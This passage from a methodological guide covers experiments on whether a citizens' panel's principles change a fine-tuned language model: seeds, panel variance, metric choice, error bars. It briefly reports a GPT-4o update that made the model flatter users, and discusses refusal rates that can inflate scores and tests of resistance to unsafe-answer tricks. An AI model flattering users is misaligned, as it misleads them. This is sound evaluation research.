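Input sets often can't be matched in every respect. In Sana and colleagues' study, the full pool yielded 57,750 preference pairs and the panel only 5,737. They trained every model for the same 3,538 optimiser steps, drawing repeatedly on the pairs in the smaller set. This equalised the amount of training, but the panel's model saw each pair an average of about 20 times, compared with twice for the full-pool model.

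Training also changed the models' weights by different amounts. Sana and colleagues treated each model's weights as one long list of numbers, then divided the distance between the lists before and after training by the size of the starting list. The change was 0.240% for the full-pool model and 0.275% for the panel's model, or about 15% larger. They then retrained the panel's model for only 2,200 steps, which reduced its change to 0.242%, and shortened the 230-rater model's training in the same way. The order of the five models stayed the same. The panel's model had originally beaten an average of 2.46 of the other four and the full-pool model 1.93. With the retrained models, the figures were 2.44 and 1.94. The larger weight change therefore explains little of that gap, although models whose weights move equally far can still change differently in behaviour, because the weights can move in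 different directions.

#### When the input itself changes what should match

Sometimes the public's input is supposed to change one of these quantities. If a panel has more to say than the developer did, its longer list is part of its contribution. If its ratings differ more than the developer's from how the model already behaves, training on them will change the weights more, and stopping early to match the size of the change removes some of the effect the developer wants to measure. But if the developer leaves the arms unmatched, a critic can reasonably reply that any longer list would have had the same effect.

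If the two lists differ in length, the developer can run two comparisons. Suppose the developer has 20 principles and the panel has 30. One comparison uses all 30, as the panel delivered them, and measures the total effect of adopting the panel's list. The other uses 20 of the 30, chosen at random, and measures the effect of the content when both lists have the same number of principles. This second comparison should use several random selections, since one might leave out the principle about both sides.

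If the score rises in both comparisons, the amount of material can't be the whole explanation. If it rises only with all 30, the extra length may be responsible, or the trimming may have removed something that mattered. An arm with the developer's 20 principles and 10 fillers would help distinguish these explanations. The developer should say in advance which comparison supports its main claim, so that it doesn't simply lead with the larger result.

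### Two experiments that changed the data on purpose

Neither of these experiments used public input, but both put several of these controls into practice with language models.

#### Amplified, attenuated, reversed and control data

English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books". Linguists who believe in statistical preemption think people learn to avoid the second form because they keep hearing the first where the second could have been used. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether language models also learn this way in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on data that changed how often 10 verbs appeared in each form.

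They scored each verb using surprisal, which is higher for less probable words: a word with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\log_2 p$ bits. The score is the average surprisal per word of the unusual form minus that of the usual form, so a higher score means the model assigns the unusual form a lower probability per word relative to the usual form. Each arm had five runs with different seeds.

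| Training data | Average change in score (bits per word) | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified: usual form made three times as frequent | +0.73 | +0.66 to +0.84 |
| Attenuated: both forms equally frequent | −0.43 | −0.49 to −0.38 |
| Reversed: unusual form made three times as frequent | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.24 |
| Control: balanced data for 10 other verbs | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.06 |

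Every arm had 5,000 sentences, 500 for each verb, built from templates of 8 to 12 words with the same variety of subjects and objects. All arms used the same settings. No two of the ranges overlap, so differences between seeds can't plausibly explain the results.

The reversed data had a much smaller effect than the amplified data. Guo and colleagues see this as evidence for preemption, in which most of the learning comes from seeing the usual form. They acknowledge another explanation, that GPT-2 had already seen far more of the usual form in its original training, so the amplified data reinforced an existing preference while the reversed data worked against it. The same could happen with a reversed principle. If the town's starting model already tends to give both sides, a principle of giving one side might barely change it, and that result would be little evidence of how strongly the panel's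 own principle works.

The control arm is weaker than an ideal placebo because its score comes from different verbs, which might be harder to shift. A closer placebo would train on the original 10 verbs with the two forms in their usual proportions. Guo and colleagues also seem to have used verbs rather than training runs as the sample in their significance tests. The test for the amplified arm has nine degrees of freedom, which fits 10 verbs and not five seeds, so it addresses whether the result would extend to other verbs. The evidence that the result would hold after retraining is the narrow range across seeds.

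#### Two base models crossed with two datasets

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether a language model's human-like reasoning biases come from its original training or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two sets of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, while keeping Flan's mix of tasks.

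They then scored each model from −1 to 1 on 32 biases, with a positive score meaning the model leans the way people do. The biases include belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) and status-quo bias (preferring things as they are).

| Base model | Dataset | Belief bias, valid arguments (three runs) | Status-quo bias (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.53, −0.44, 0.27 |
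| OLMo | Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.04, −0.04, −0.06 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | −0.01, 0.05, 0.52 |

For belief bias, all six OLMo models score below zero and all six T5 models score above it, regardless of training dataset. For status-quo bias, two of the four model-dataset combinations have one run far from the other two, so a comparison with one run per combination could have supported almost any conclusion.

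Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models first by base model and then by dataset, and measured how well each grouping fitted across all 32 biases together. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a higher score means that models resemble their own group more than the other. Grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028, while random groupings averaged 0.014. The base model mattered more, although 0.104 is still a loose grouping. When they used bias scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, the dataset grouping was also distinguishable from chance, at 0.034 against 0.066 for the base model.

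A public principle may still have a substantial effect, because the town's panel asked for a specific behaviour, whereas nobody wrote Flan or Tulu-2 to change these biases. The comparison between base models also combines several differences, since OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training settings as well as pretraining data. The result is still a good reason to fine-tune each base model on every input set when resources allow. If the panel's principle adds 5 points to one base model and nothing to another, the developer should limit its claim to the first.

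### Does sharing a seed isolate the input?

If both arms use the same seed, the two models start with the same adapter values and can see their data in the same order. It seems to follow that any remaining difference comes from the input. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends reusing each seed in both arms as a way to detect smaller differences, and Reveron-Fonseca did this with 30 seeds. Whether it helps depends on how closely the paired runs move together. If scores in both arms have standard deviation $\sigma$, then

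$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{difference}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs. It is 1 if a seed that is lucky in one arm is equally lucky in the other, and 0 if luck in one says nothing about the other. The formula comes from adding the two variances and subtracting twice the covariance, which is $\rho\sigma^2$. With $n$ pairs, the variance of the average difference is this figure divided by $n$.

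For the town, $\sigma$ was about 3.1 points.

| Correlation between paired runs | Standard deviation of the difference (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 4.4 |
| −0.5 | 5.4 |

About 23% of the variance in the town's scores is answer-sampling noise, which the paired models don't share. The correlation therefore couldn't get much above 0.77 even if training noise were identical in the two arms. Questioning the models more would raise that limit.

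Pairing runs by seed can make the estimate of an effect much more precise. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) simulated an economy in which a government and 100 households learn by trial and error, and compared outcomes with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for national income and wealth inequality. With one of the government's objectives, the 95% interval for the change in wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, and −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored the pairing. Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax regimes the simulation settles into, and that the basic income only adjusts the outcome within that regime.

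Fine-tuning on different data may not behave like this, because the first changed example creates a small difference that training can amplify. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with the same data order and other random choices. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, as in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. After that, the original seed may have little influence on which solution each model reaches.

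More encouragingly for fine-tuning, Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and extra pretraining reduced it for some language models. They measured whether two networks reached similar solutions, which is related to $\rho$ but not the same.

The published scores from the two experiments above allow a rough check. Guo and colleagues list the result for every seed. The same-seed correlation between the amplified and attenuated arms was −0.97. The third seed gave the largest rise with amplified data and the largest fall with attenuated data, so it may have made the model learn more strongly from either dataset. When two arms push in opposite directions, a seed with that effect moves them further apart, so sharing seeds makes the difference between them noisier. The standard deviation of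 the difference was 0.12 bits with same-seed pairs and would have been about 0.09 with unrelated runs. The same-seed correlation between the amplified and control arms was 0.55.

For Itzhak and colleagues' models, the correlation between runs with the same number on the two datasets, pooled over all the biases, is about −0.1 for OLMo and 0.2 for T5. One would expect correlations this weak if sharing a seed had almost no effect, but Itzhak and colleagues don't state that runs with the same number shared a seed.

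The town's developer therefore has to estimate $\rho$ from several pairs rather than assume a value. Five pairs give only a rough estimate, since they would show a correlation beyond ±0.88 about one time in 20 even if the true correlation were zero. With 20 pairs, that threshold falls to ±0.44. For the comparison itself, it is simpler to use the standard deviation of the paired differences, which already reflects the correlation.

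One pair wouldn't be enough even if the correlation were high, because an input's effect can depend on the seed. *f-INE* reports that estimates of a training example's influence vary between training runs, so it defines influence by how easily one can distinguish the distribution of results with the example from the distribution without it.

Sharing seeds is still worthwhile in most designs.

- It stops anyone from choosing favourable seeds for one arm.
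- If $\rho$ turns out to be positive, the comparison becomes more precise at no extra training cost. If it is zero, the developer loses very little.
- It provides a check on the software. If the developer puts the same input set and seed through both arms' pipelines, the weights should match exactly on repeatable hardware. If they don't, the arms differ in some way that nobody planned.

Using the same seed for both arms helps only if the data also line up, because a given seed shuffles 5,000 items and 5,100 items into unrelated orders. It is better to give both arms the same number of items and put each changed item in the position of the one it replaces.

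### Panels and runs are separate sources of variation

Changing the seed doesn't affect which residents sat on the panel or what they asked for, so a researcher could do a hundred runs on one panel's principles and learn nothing about what another panel would have produced.

Panel-draw variation has several causes. According to *Maximally Random Sortition (2026)*, organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite a large random sample of people, and an algorithm then picks the panel at random from those who volunteer, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age and sex. The quotas keep those characteristics steady but not opinions, and a group without a quota can be well represented on one panel and missing from the next. Chance also matters once the panel meets, because a persuasive member may put an issue on the agenda that another panel would never have discussed.

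To measure this, the developer needs several panels and several runs for each panel. The invented layout below has four panels with four runs each, and shows the percentage of the 400 questions that each model answers by presenting both sides.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 46 | 49 | 44 | 49 | 47 |
| Panel B | 50 | 53 | 51 | 46 | 50 |
| Panel C | 41 | 44 | 47 | 44 | 44 |
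| Panel D | 48 | 42 | 47 | 43 | 45 |

Differences along a row come from training and answer sampling, because the input set is the same. Their variance, averaged over the four rows, is 7.3. The panel averages have a variance of 7.0, but some of this is left over from the runs, since an average of four runs still carries a quarter of their variance. Subtracting that part leaves

$$\sqrt{7.0 - \frac{7.3}{4}} \approx 2.3$$

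points as the estimated standard deviation due to the panels. With only four panels, this is a rough figure.

For $P$ panels with $R$ runs each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{panel}}^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{PR}$$

Extra runs reduce only the second term. In the town, the overall average is 46.5% with a standard error of 1.3 points. Treating the 16 models as independent results would give a standard error of 0.85 points, which is too small. With Panel A alone, the uncertainty about the wider public could not fall below about 2.3 points, however many models the developer trained. The developer's own principles are a single fixed list, so that arm needs repeated runs but no panels.

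The developer also has to repeat the whole selection process for the second panel, starting with the invitations. If the developer picks the second panel from the same volunteers, the comparison leaves out chance variation in who volunteers, and the panels may share members. Two panels of 40 drawn independently from 200 volunteers will have 8 people in common on average, or more if quotas make some people more likely to be chosen. Sending new invitations avoids both problems but costs more.

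A cheaper substitute is to split one panel into two random halves and train a model on each half's input. Smaller panels vary more. If members contribute equally and independently, the part of the gap due to membership will typically be about 1.4 times as large as between two full panels, and the developer can scale that part down. This works reasonably well if members rated answers alone at home, but badly if they deliberated, because both halves took part in the same discussions and will agree more than two separate panels would.

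## Choosing which behaviours to measure

The town's developer can now train two arms whose input sets differ only in the panel's principle, but it still has to decide what to measure. If it tries 50 unrelated metrics after training, two or three on average will pass the usual 5% test by chance, and it could report those as the panel's effect. If it relies on one general benchmark, it may miss a real effect. It is safer to work out from the input what should change, and to write that down before training.

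### From a principle to a prediction

For each principle or set of preference pairs that differs between the arms, the developer predicts what a model that had learned it would do differently, on which questions and in which direction. For the citizens' panel, the developer could make these four predictions.

| Metric | Role | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Contested local questions answered with both sides | Target | Rises by about 5 points |
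| Contested national questions, such as the voting age, answered with both sides | Near transfer | Rises, but by less |
| Settled factual questions answered as if they had two sides | Control | Changes by less than 2 points |
| Routine questions, such as library opening hours, answered correctly | Control | Changes by less than 2 points |

A near-transfer metric measures whether the behaviour carries over to similar questions that the input didn't mention. If the model's answers change only on the local questions, the panel still got what it asked for, but the model has learned the behaviour narrowly.

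Control metrics cover behaviour that the new principle should not affect. If the model starts to give two sides on settled facts, it has learned to hedge everything, which the panel did not request. If it makes more mistakes about library hours, something other than balance has changed. A control is only useful if its score could change, so a quiz on which every model scores 100% is a poor choice.

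Suppose the target rises by 5 points, give or take 4, and a control rises by 4, give or take 5. Only the target's rise is clearly above zero, but the two rises are almost the same, so the result is weak evidence that the principle affected the target more than the control. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between two models, and estimates the difference between their changes directly. The developer can do the same with a target and a control, as long as it measures both on the same scale.

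Predicting the size of a change as well as its direction makes it harder to present a weak result as a success. Before their reinforcement learning run, Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote down how much they expected each behaviour to improve. The model's compliance with explicit requests to think in English then rose by 9.1 points, which they reported as a real gain that fell short of their target.

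### Six kinds of metric

| Kind of metric | What the town could measure |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | How often the model picks the right option on questions about local government |
| Rate of a defined behaviour | The share of the 400 questions it answers with both sides |
| Log-probability of a fixed answer | How likely it is to produce a two-sided answer that someone wrote in advance |
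| Pairwise win rate | How often a judge finds its answer more balanced than another model's |
| Distance between opinion distributions | How far its answers to a survey are from the residents' answers |
| Whole-output two-sample test | Whether two models' answers differ in any way at all |

**Multiple-choice benchmarks** are easy to score and need no judge. But they mostly test knowledge, and a change in answering habits can look like a change in ability. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, explains that its developers dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ because models kept switching between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the rarer one. In the Greek study, changing the seed once cut a model's accuracy on "true" logic items from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on "false" and "unknown" items stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos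 concluded that the model had become more likely to answer "unknown", not worse at logic.

**The rate of a defined behaviour** is the number of answers that meet a written definition, divided by the number of questions. It is usually the closest match to what the public asked for. Its weakness is that someone has to decide what meets the definition, such as whether "some residents disagree" counts as giving the other side. It also ignores degree, so one weak counterargument may count as much as three good ones.

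**The log-probability of a fixed answer** avoids grading altogether. The developer writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$ and computes how probable the model finds it. Dividing by the answer's length in bytes, $B$, gives

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

which is lower when the answer is more probable. This measure can register changes too small to alter what the model writes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared it with ordinary scores such as accuracy, using the spread of scores across different models divided by the variation within one training run. Switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on a set of school mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of programming tasks.

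A model may never write a prepared answer, even if training makes that answer much more probable. Direct preference optimisation makes this problem worse because its objective is calculated directly from such probabilities, so an increase might show only that training improved the objective.

**A pairwise win rate** comes from a judge who sees two models' answers to the same question and picks one. Counting a tie as half a win,

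$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A win rate can pick up differences that are hard to define in advance. It depends on the opponent as well as the model, so every model in both arms should be compared with the same opponent.

**The distance between opinion distributions** suits input that is meant to bring a model's views closer to the public's. da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, use the normalised earth mover's distance. Take a survey question with $K$ ordered options. Let $M_k$ be the share of the model's answers that fall in the first $k$ options, and $R_k$ the same share for the public. The distance is

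$$\frac{|M_1 - R_1| + |M_2 - R_2| + \dots + |M_{K-1} - R_{K-1}|}{K-1}$$

The normalised Wasserstein distance runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when all the answers in one are at the opposite end of the scale from all the answers in the other. Suppose residents rate a plan to close the high street from 1 to 4, and 40% choose 1, 10% choose 2, 10% choose 3 and 40% choose 4. If the model's answers split 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, both averages are 2.5, but the distance is 0.2 because the model's answers understate how divided the town is.

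*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) averages such distances over many questions, and shows that the average can miss how well a model reproduces which opinions go together. It compares a model fine-tuned on text by particular demographic groups with one that was only prompted to answer as a member of each group. The fine-tuned model came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but the prompted one was slightly better at reproducing which opinions go together, though neither was good at it. A more basic problem for the town is that the panel asked for both sides of each question, and an assistant that does this perfectly may be no closer to the residents' own opinions.

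**A whole-output two-sample test** looks for any difference between two models' answers. The best-known version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, which is a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers are. If $a$ and $a'$ are answers from one model, $b$ and $b'$ are answers from the other, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many answers, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

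This measure is large when answers from the same model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's answers. With kernels that *AgentProv* (2026) calls characteristic, it is zero only if the two models give every answer with the same probability.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a test whose kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or piece of a word. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the passages were unrelated to programming.

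A test this sensitive can also distinguish two models that differ only in their seeds, so a positive result shows only that two particular models differ. The town needs to know whether the panel had an effect, and for that the developer would have to show that models from different arms are further apart than models from the same arm. Both arms also need to use the same software to generate answers, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a change of software could produce a false result.

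### Weighing the expected effect against the noise

If several metrics fit the same prediction, the developer can rank them by dividing the change it expects in each one by that metric's standard deviation across runs with the same input set.

$$r = \frac{|\text{expected change}|}{s}$$

With $n$ runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is $s\sqrt{2/n}$, so the expected change is $r\sqrt{n/2}$ standard errors. Doubling $r$ therefore helps as much as training four times as many models.

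The developer could estimate $s$ from pilot runs, which are models trained only to plan the experiment, but the eight models already trained on the old principles would be enough. These invented figures compare four ways of measuring balance.

| Metric | Expected change | Standard deviation between runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that give both sides | 5 points | 3.1 points | 1.6 |
| Arguments given for the less favoured side, per answer | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
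| Win rate for balance against one fixed model | 6 points | 5 points | 1.2 |
| Bits per byte of a prepared two-sided answer | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4.0 |

Bits per byte has the best ratio and is a reasonable secondary metric, but the panel didn't ask for a change in probabilities. The developer should choose the target metric from those that describe the behaviour the panel requested. Of these, counting arguments looks better than a simple yes or no.

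Real ratios can be much higher. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) describes a bias score computed from a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on two datasets produced average scores 0.38 apart, while the standard deviations across three seeds were 0.013 and 0.024, so the ratio is about 20. Three seeds per dataset are few, but even if the true noise were three times as large, the ratio would still be above 6.

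Heineman and colleagues have evidence that a ratio of this kind is useful. They took existing models trained on 25 different datasets and checked whether each benchmark ranked the datasets in the same order for small models as for larger ones. The ratio of the spread between models to the noise predicted this agreement with a correlation of 0.79, while neither quantity predicted it well alone. But their numerator measures something different from the town's, and a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones may not respond to a principle about balance.

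They also found that seed noise can be approximated from a single run by measuring how much a score moves between the last few saved versions of the model. Across benchmarks, this closely tracked the variation from starting weights and from data order. A developer doing fine-tuning could use it to discard metrics that are too noisy early on, but should still measure $s$ with separate runs, because the finding comes from models trained from scratch.

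The developer shouldn't reuse the pilot runs in the final test, because choosing a metric on the basis of its results makes those results look better than they are. Suppose the pilot also included four models trained on the new principles. With a standard deviation of 3.1 points, the measured change would have a standard error of

$$3.1\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 1.9$$

points. If the developer tried ten unrelated metrics, each this noisy and none affected by the panel, the largest apparent rise would average about 3 points. Fresh runs have no such bias. For the same reason, it is better to take the expected change from the smallest effect that would matter to the panel than from a small pilot.

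### Scores that stay still or move for the wrong reason

If a behaviour is already near its maximum rate, measuring it can hide a real effect. If the old assistant gave both sides on 96% of the questions, the new principle could add at most 4 points. The runs would also bunch together near the top, so the metric would look reliable where it is least informative. Harder questions fix this. Near zero, relative changes can exaggerate an effect, because a rise from 0.5% to 1% doubles the rate but adds only half a point. For this reason, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives absolute differences between seeds instead of relative ones.

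Combined scores can hide changes that cancel. Suppose the developer counts how many of 200 contested and 200 settled questions the assistant handles properly. If it gives both sides on 10 more contested questions but also invents a second side on 10 more settled ones, the total doesn't change. *Persuasion Index* (2026), which fine-tuned a text classifier with ten seeds, may show a similar effect. On one dataset, accuracy was steady, averaging 0.510 with a standard deviation of 0.022, but recall, the share of true cases the classifier found, varied much more, averaging 0.590 with a standard deviation of 0.256.

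If the grader drops refusals, a model that refuses more often can appear to give balanced answers more often. Say the old model gives both sides on 168 of the 400 questions, or 42%. The new model also does so on 168, but refuses 60 that the old one answered with one side. Without the refusals, the new score is 168 out of 340, or 49%. The developer should keep all 400 questions in the denominator and report refusals separately. Refusal rates can also be noisy. In *Safety for Whom?*, two seeds differed by up to 8 points in how often the model refused harmless requests, compared with 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful ones. Sampling alone can also change whether a trained model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that at a temperature of 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal on some attempts and an answer on others.

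Longer answers have more room to present a second side, and some judges favour them. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rejected any metric that tracked output length. For example, they had considered counting sentences to measure reasoning steps, but the count was effectively the word count divided by about 12. Rejecting all such metrics is too strict for the town, because presenting both sides properly takes more words. The developer could instead ask every model to answer in at most 100 words and see whether the difference remains.

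Format failures, which lowered one model's accuracy in the Greek study, also need to be counted separately. If the grader looks for two lists with headings, a model that puts both sides in one paragraph will appear to have ignored the panel.

### Do trained models follow individual principles?

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *C3AI*. They fine-tuned two copies of a version of Llama-3-8B on 11,230 conversations from a dataset about avoiding harm. One copy used 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. The other used 15 of these, chosen by a statistical method that removes overlapping principles. Both fine-tuned models and the starting model answered 300 test prompts. For each of the 58 principles, a judge model then chose whether the fine-tuned model's answer or the starting model's answer fitted the principle better. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference.

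| Principle | Among the 15? | Win rate, 58 principles | Win rate, 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least threatening or aggressive | yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Avoids posing as a medical authority | no | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | no | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Friendly and socially acceptable | no | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Puts humanity's good before the assistant's interests | yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
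| Morally aware without being condescending | yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| All 58 together | | 45.5% | 45.9% |

With 300 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 points, so the choice of test prompts doesn't explain the gaps between the best and worst principles. The models tended to do well on principles about avoiding something specific and badly on broad, positive ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models find clear rules easier to follow. They had found the opposite pattern before training, when they used principles only to choose between existing answers, and positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of matching the answer that people preferred. A developer therefore can't assume that a principle that works well for judging answers will work equally well for training.

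The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning may have made the answers more cautious in general. Such answers would win on caution and lose on friendliness whichever principles were in the list. The principle about medical authority was not among the 15 used to train one model, yet that model did as well on it as the model trained with it. Both models were trained on the principle about humanity's good, and both did badly on it. Win rates against the starting model can't separate this general shift from the effect of a single principle. To separate them, the developer has to train with and without the principle, as in the town's experiment.

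Comparing the two fine-tuned models isolates the choice of principles. On a test of resistance to prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers, the model trained on 15 principles scored 67.9% and the one trained on 58 scored 58.0%. Their scores on a general knowledge test, used as a control, were nearly the same, at 66.3% and 66.0%. But Kyrychenko and colleagues report only one model for each list of principles and no repeat training with other seeds, so the 10-point difference could partly or wholly reflect random variation in training.

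### Fine-tuning towards a country's opinions

Da Silva and colleagues used survey answers instead of principles. They fine-tuned six open models towards Germany and, separately, towards Mexico, using questions from the World Values Survey. They then asked each model four other survey questions, about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust, and had it answer as people from up to 687 demographic groups in five countries.

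The Population Fidelity Score combines three parts, each between 0 and 1. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's real answers and the model's answers for that group. Adaptability is highest when the model's answers differ between groups as much as the real answers do. Structure is the correlation between how similar each pair of groups is in the model's answers and how similar it is in the survey, with negative values set to zero.

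$$\text{score} = (\text{accuracy} \times \text{adaptability} \times \text{structure})^{1/3}$$

Multiplying the parts means that a model can't make up for failing one by doing well on another.

Each country had 1,440 comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its original, covering 30 subgroups, such as women or people under 25.

| Fine-tuned towards | Score improved | Score worsened | No change |
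|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 42.5% | 49.7% | 7.8% |
| Mexico | 40.8% | 48.5% | 10.7% |

Whether fine-tuning appeared to succeed depended on the metric. Among the Mexican groups, fine-tuning towards Mexico brought the models' average answers closer to the survey's by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the fidelity score fell by 0.010.

da Silva and colleagues trained each model once per country, always with seed 42. They did repeat part of the evaluation three times, but this drew new answers from the same trained models, so it captured only answer-sampling noise. Even that varied widely between metrics. For one model and one question in Mexico, the typical 95% margin on a change was 0.110 for the fidelity score and 0.003 for agreement with the average.

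The formula partly explains this. With accuracy at 0.83 and adaptability at 0.5, increasing structure from 0 to 0.01 raises the score from 0 to 0.16. A training fluke is unlikely to go the same way in all six models, so the lack of a consistent improvement is more trustworthy than any single model's result.

### Effects that nobody predicted

A short list of predictions can't reveal an effect that nobody thought of. For example, a GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users, even though each part of the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such effects.

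The search gives two models the same prompts. Another language model reads about 20 pairs of their answers and describes how the answers differ. A separate model then reads answers to new prompts, without being told which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. The description passes if the scores reliably separate the two models after a correction for the number of descriptions tried.

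Pope and colleagues changed ten facts stored in a model's weights. A standard yes-or-no test showed almost no effect on the model's general attitudes, but the search found that the edited model drifted into unrelated remarks about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had concerned Albania's capital. The search doesn't always find a difference. When they compared a model trained to forget Harry Potter with its original, none of the 135 descriptions based on questions about personality and values passed.

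This is good evidence that narrow metrics can miss real changes, but it doesn't remove the need for predictions. The findings held on new prompts, but they weren't tested on newly trained models, and each comparison had only one model on each side. A quirk that came from the seed would show up on new prompts as reliably as an effect of the input. This doesn't matter to someone auditing a finished model, but the town's developer wants to know what effect the panel's input had.

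The developer can use both approaches by searching the pilot runs first. It should also search pairs of models trained on the same principles, to see how many differences appear when the input hasn't changed. If a difference appears repeatedly between the arms but not within them, the developer predicts its direction and tests that prediction on the final runs. Those runs are necessary anyway, and Pope and colleagues report a cost of about nine cents to produce and check a description, so the search adds little to the total cost. An unexpected effect that appears only in the final runs is still worth reporting, but the developer would need another set of models to confirm it.

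## Scoring each model precisely enough

Suppose the town's developer keeps its original metric, the percentage of 400 contested local questions for which a model presents both sides. Even for one finished model, that percentage is an estimate. The developer would have got a slightly different figure if it had used another 400 questions, sampled new answers to the same questions, or marked the same answers again.

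| Source of error in the comparison | Claim about these 400 questions | Claim about similar questions too |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the developer chose | Cancels if both arms face the same ones | Remains if the principle affects some questions more than others |
| Which answers the models happened to give | Remains | Remains |
| How the judge marked them | Cancels only if the judge is equally lenient to both arms | The same |

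### These questions or others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) provides methods for making claims about both benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, according to *New Report*, a summary of this work by the US standards agency NIST.

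Using the same questions in both arms helps a lot, even for the wider claim. Suppose the old model gives both sides 42% of the time on average, and its chance of doing so varies between questions with a variance of 0.084. A new set of 400 questions would then typically move its score by $\sqrt{0.084/400}$, or 1.4 points. If each arm had its own set, the difference between the arms would typically move by about 2 points.

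When the models answer the same questions, the choice of questions adds noise only because the principle's effect varies from question to question. Suppose the new principle raises the chance of a two-sided answer by 20 points on 100 of the questions and does nothing on the other 300. The average effect is 5 points, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points across questions. A new set of 400 questions would typically move the average effect by only $8.7/\sqrt{400}$, or 0.4 points.

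Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from these question-by-question differences. If $d_i$ is the new model's score on question $i$ minus the old model's, and $\bar{d}$ is the average over $N$ questions, the paired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

This covers the choice of questions and the sampling of answers together, but not run-to-run deviation.

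The formula also assumes that the developer chose each question independently. If the 400 questions are really 40 local issues with ten questions on each, a model that becomes more balanced about the high street will probably do so on all ten high-street questions. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each issue before squaring them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{issues}}\Big(\sum_{i \text{ in issue}}(d_i-\bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

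If scores on questions about the same issue were perfectly correlated, the true standard error would be $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times what the simpler formula gives. Real tests can come close to this ratio. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for a single model's score, against 0.44 without the adjustment. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two figures were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.46.

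### How much the answers vary

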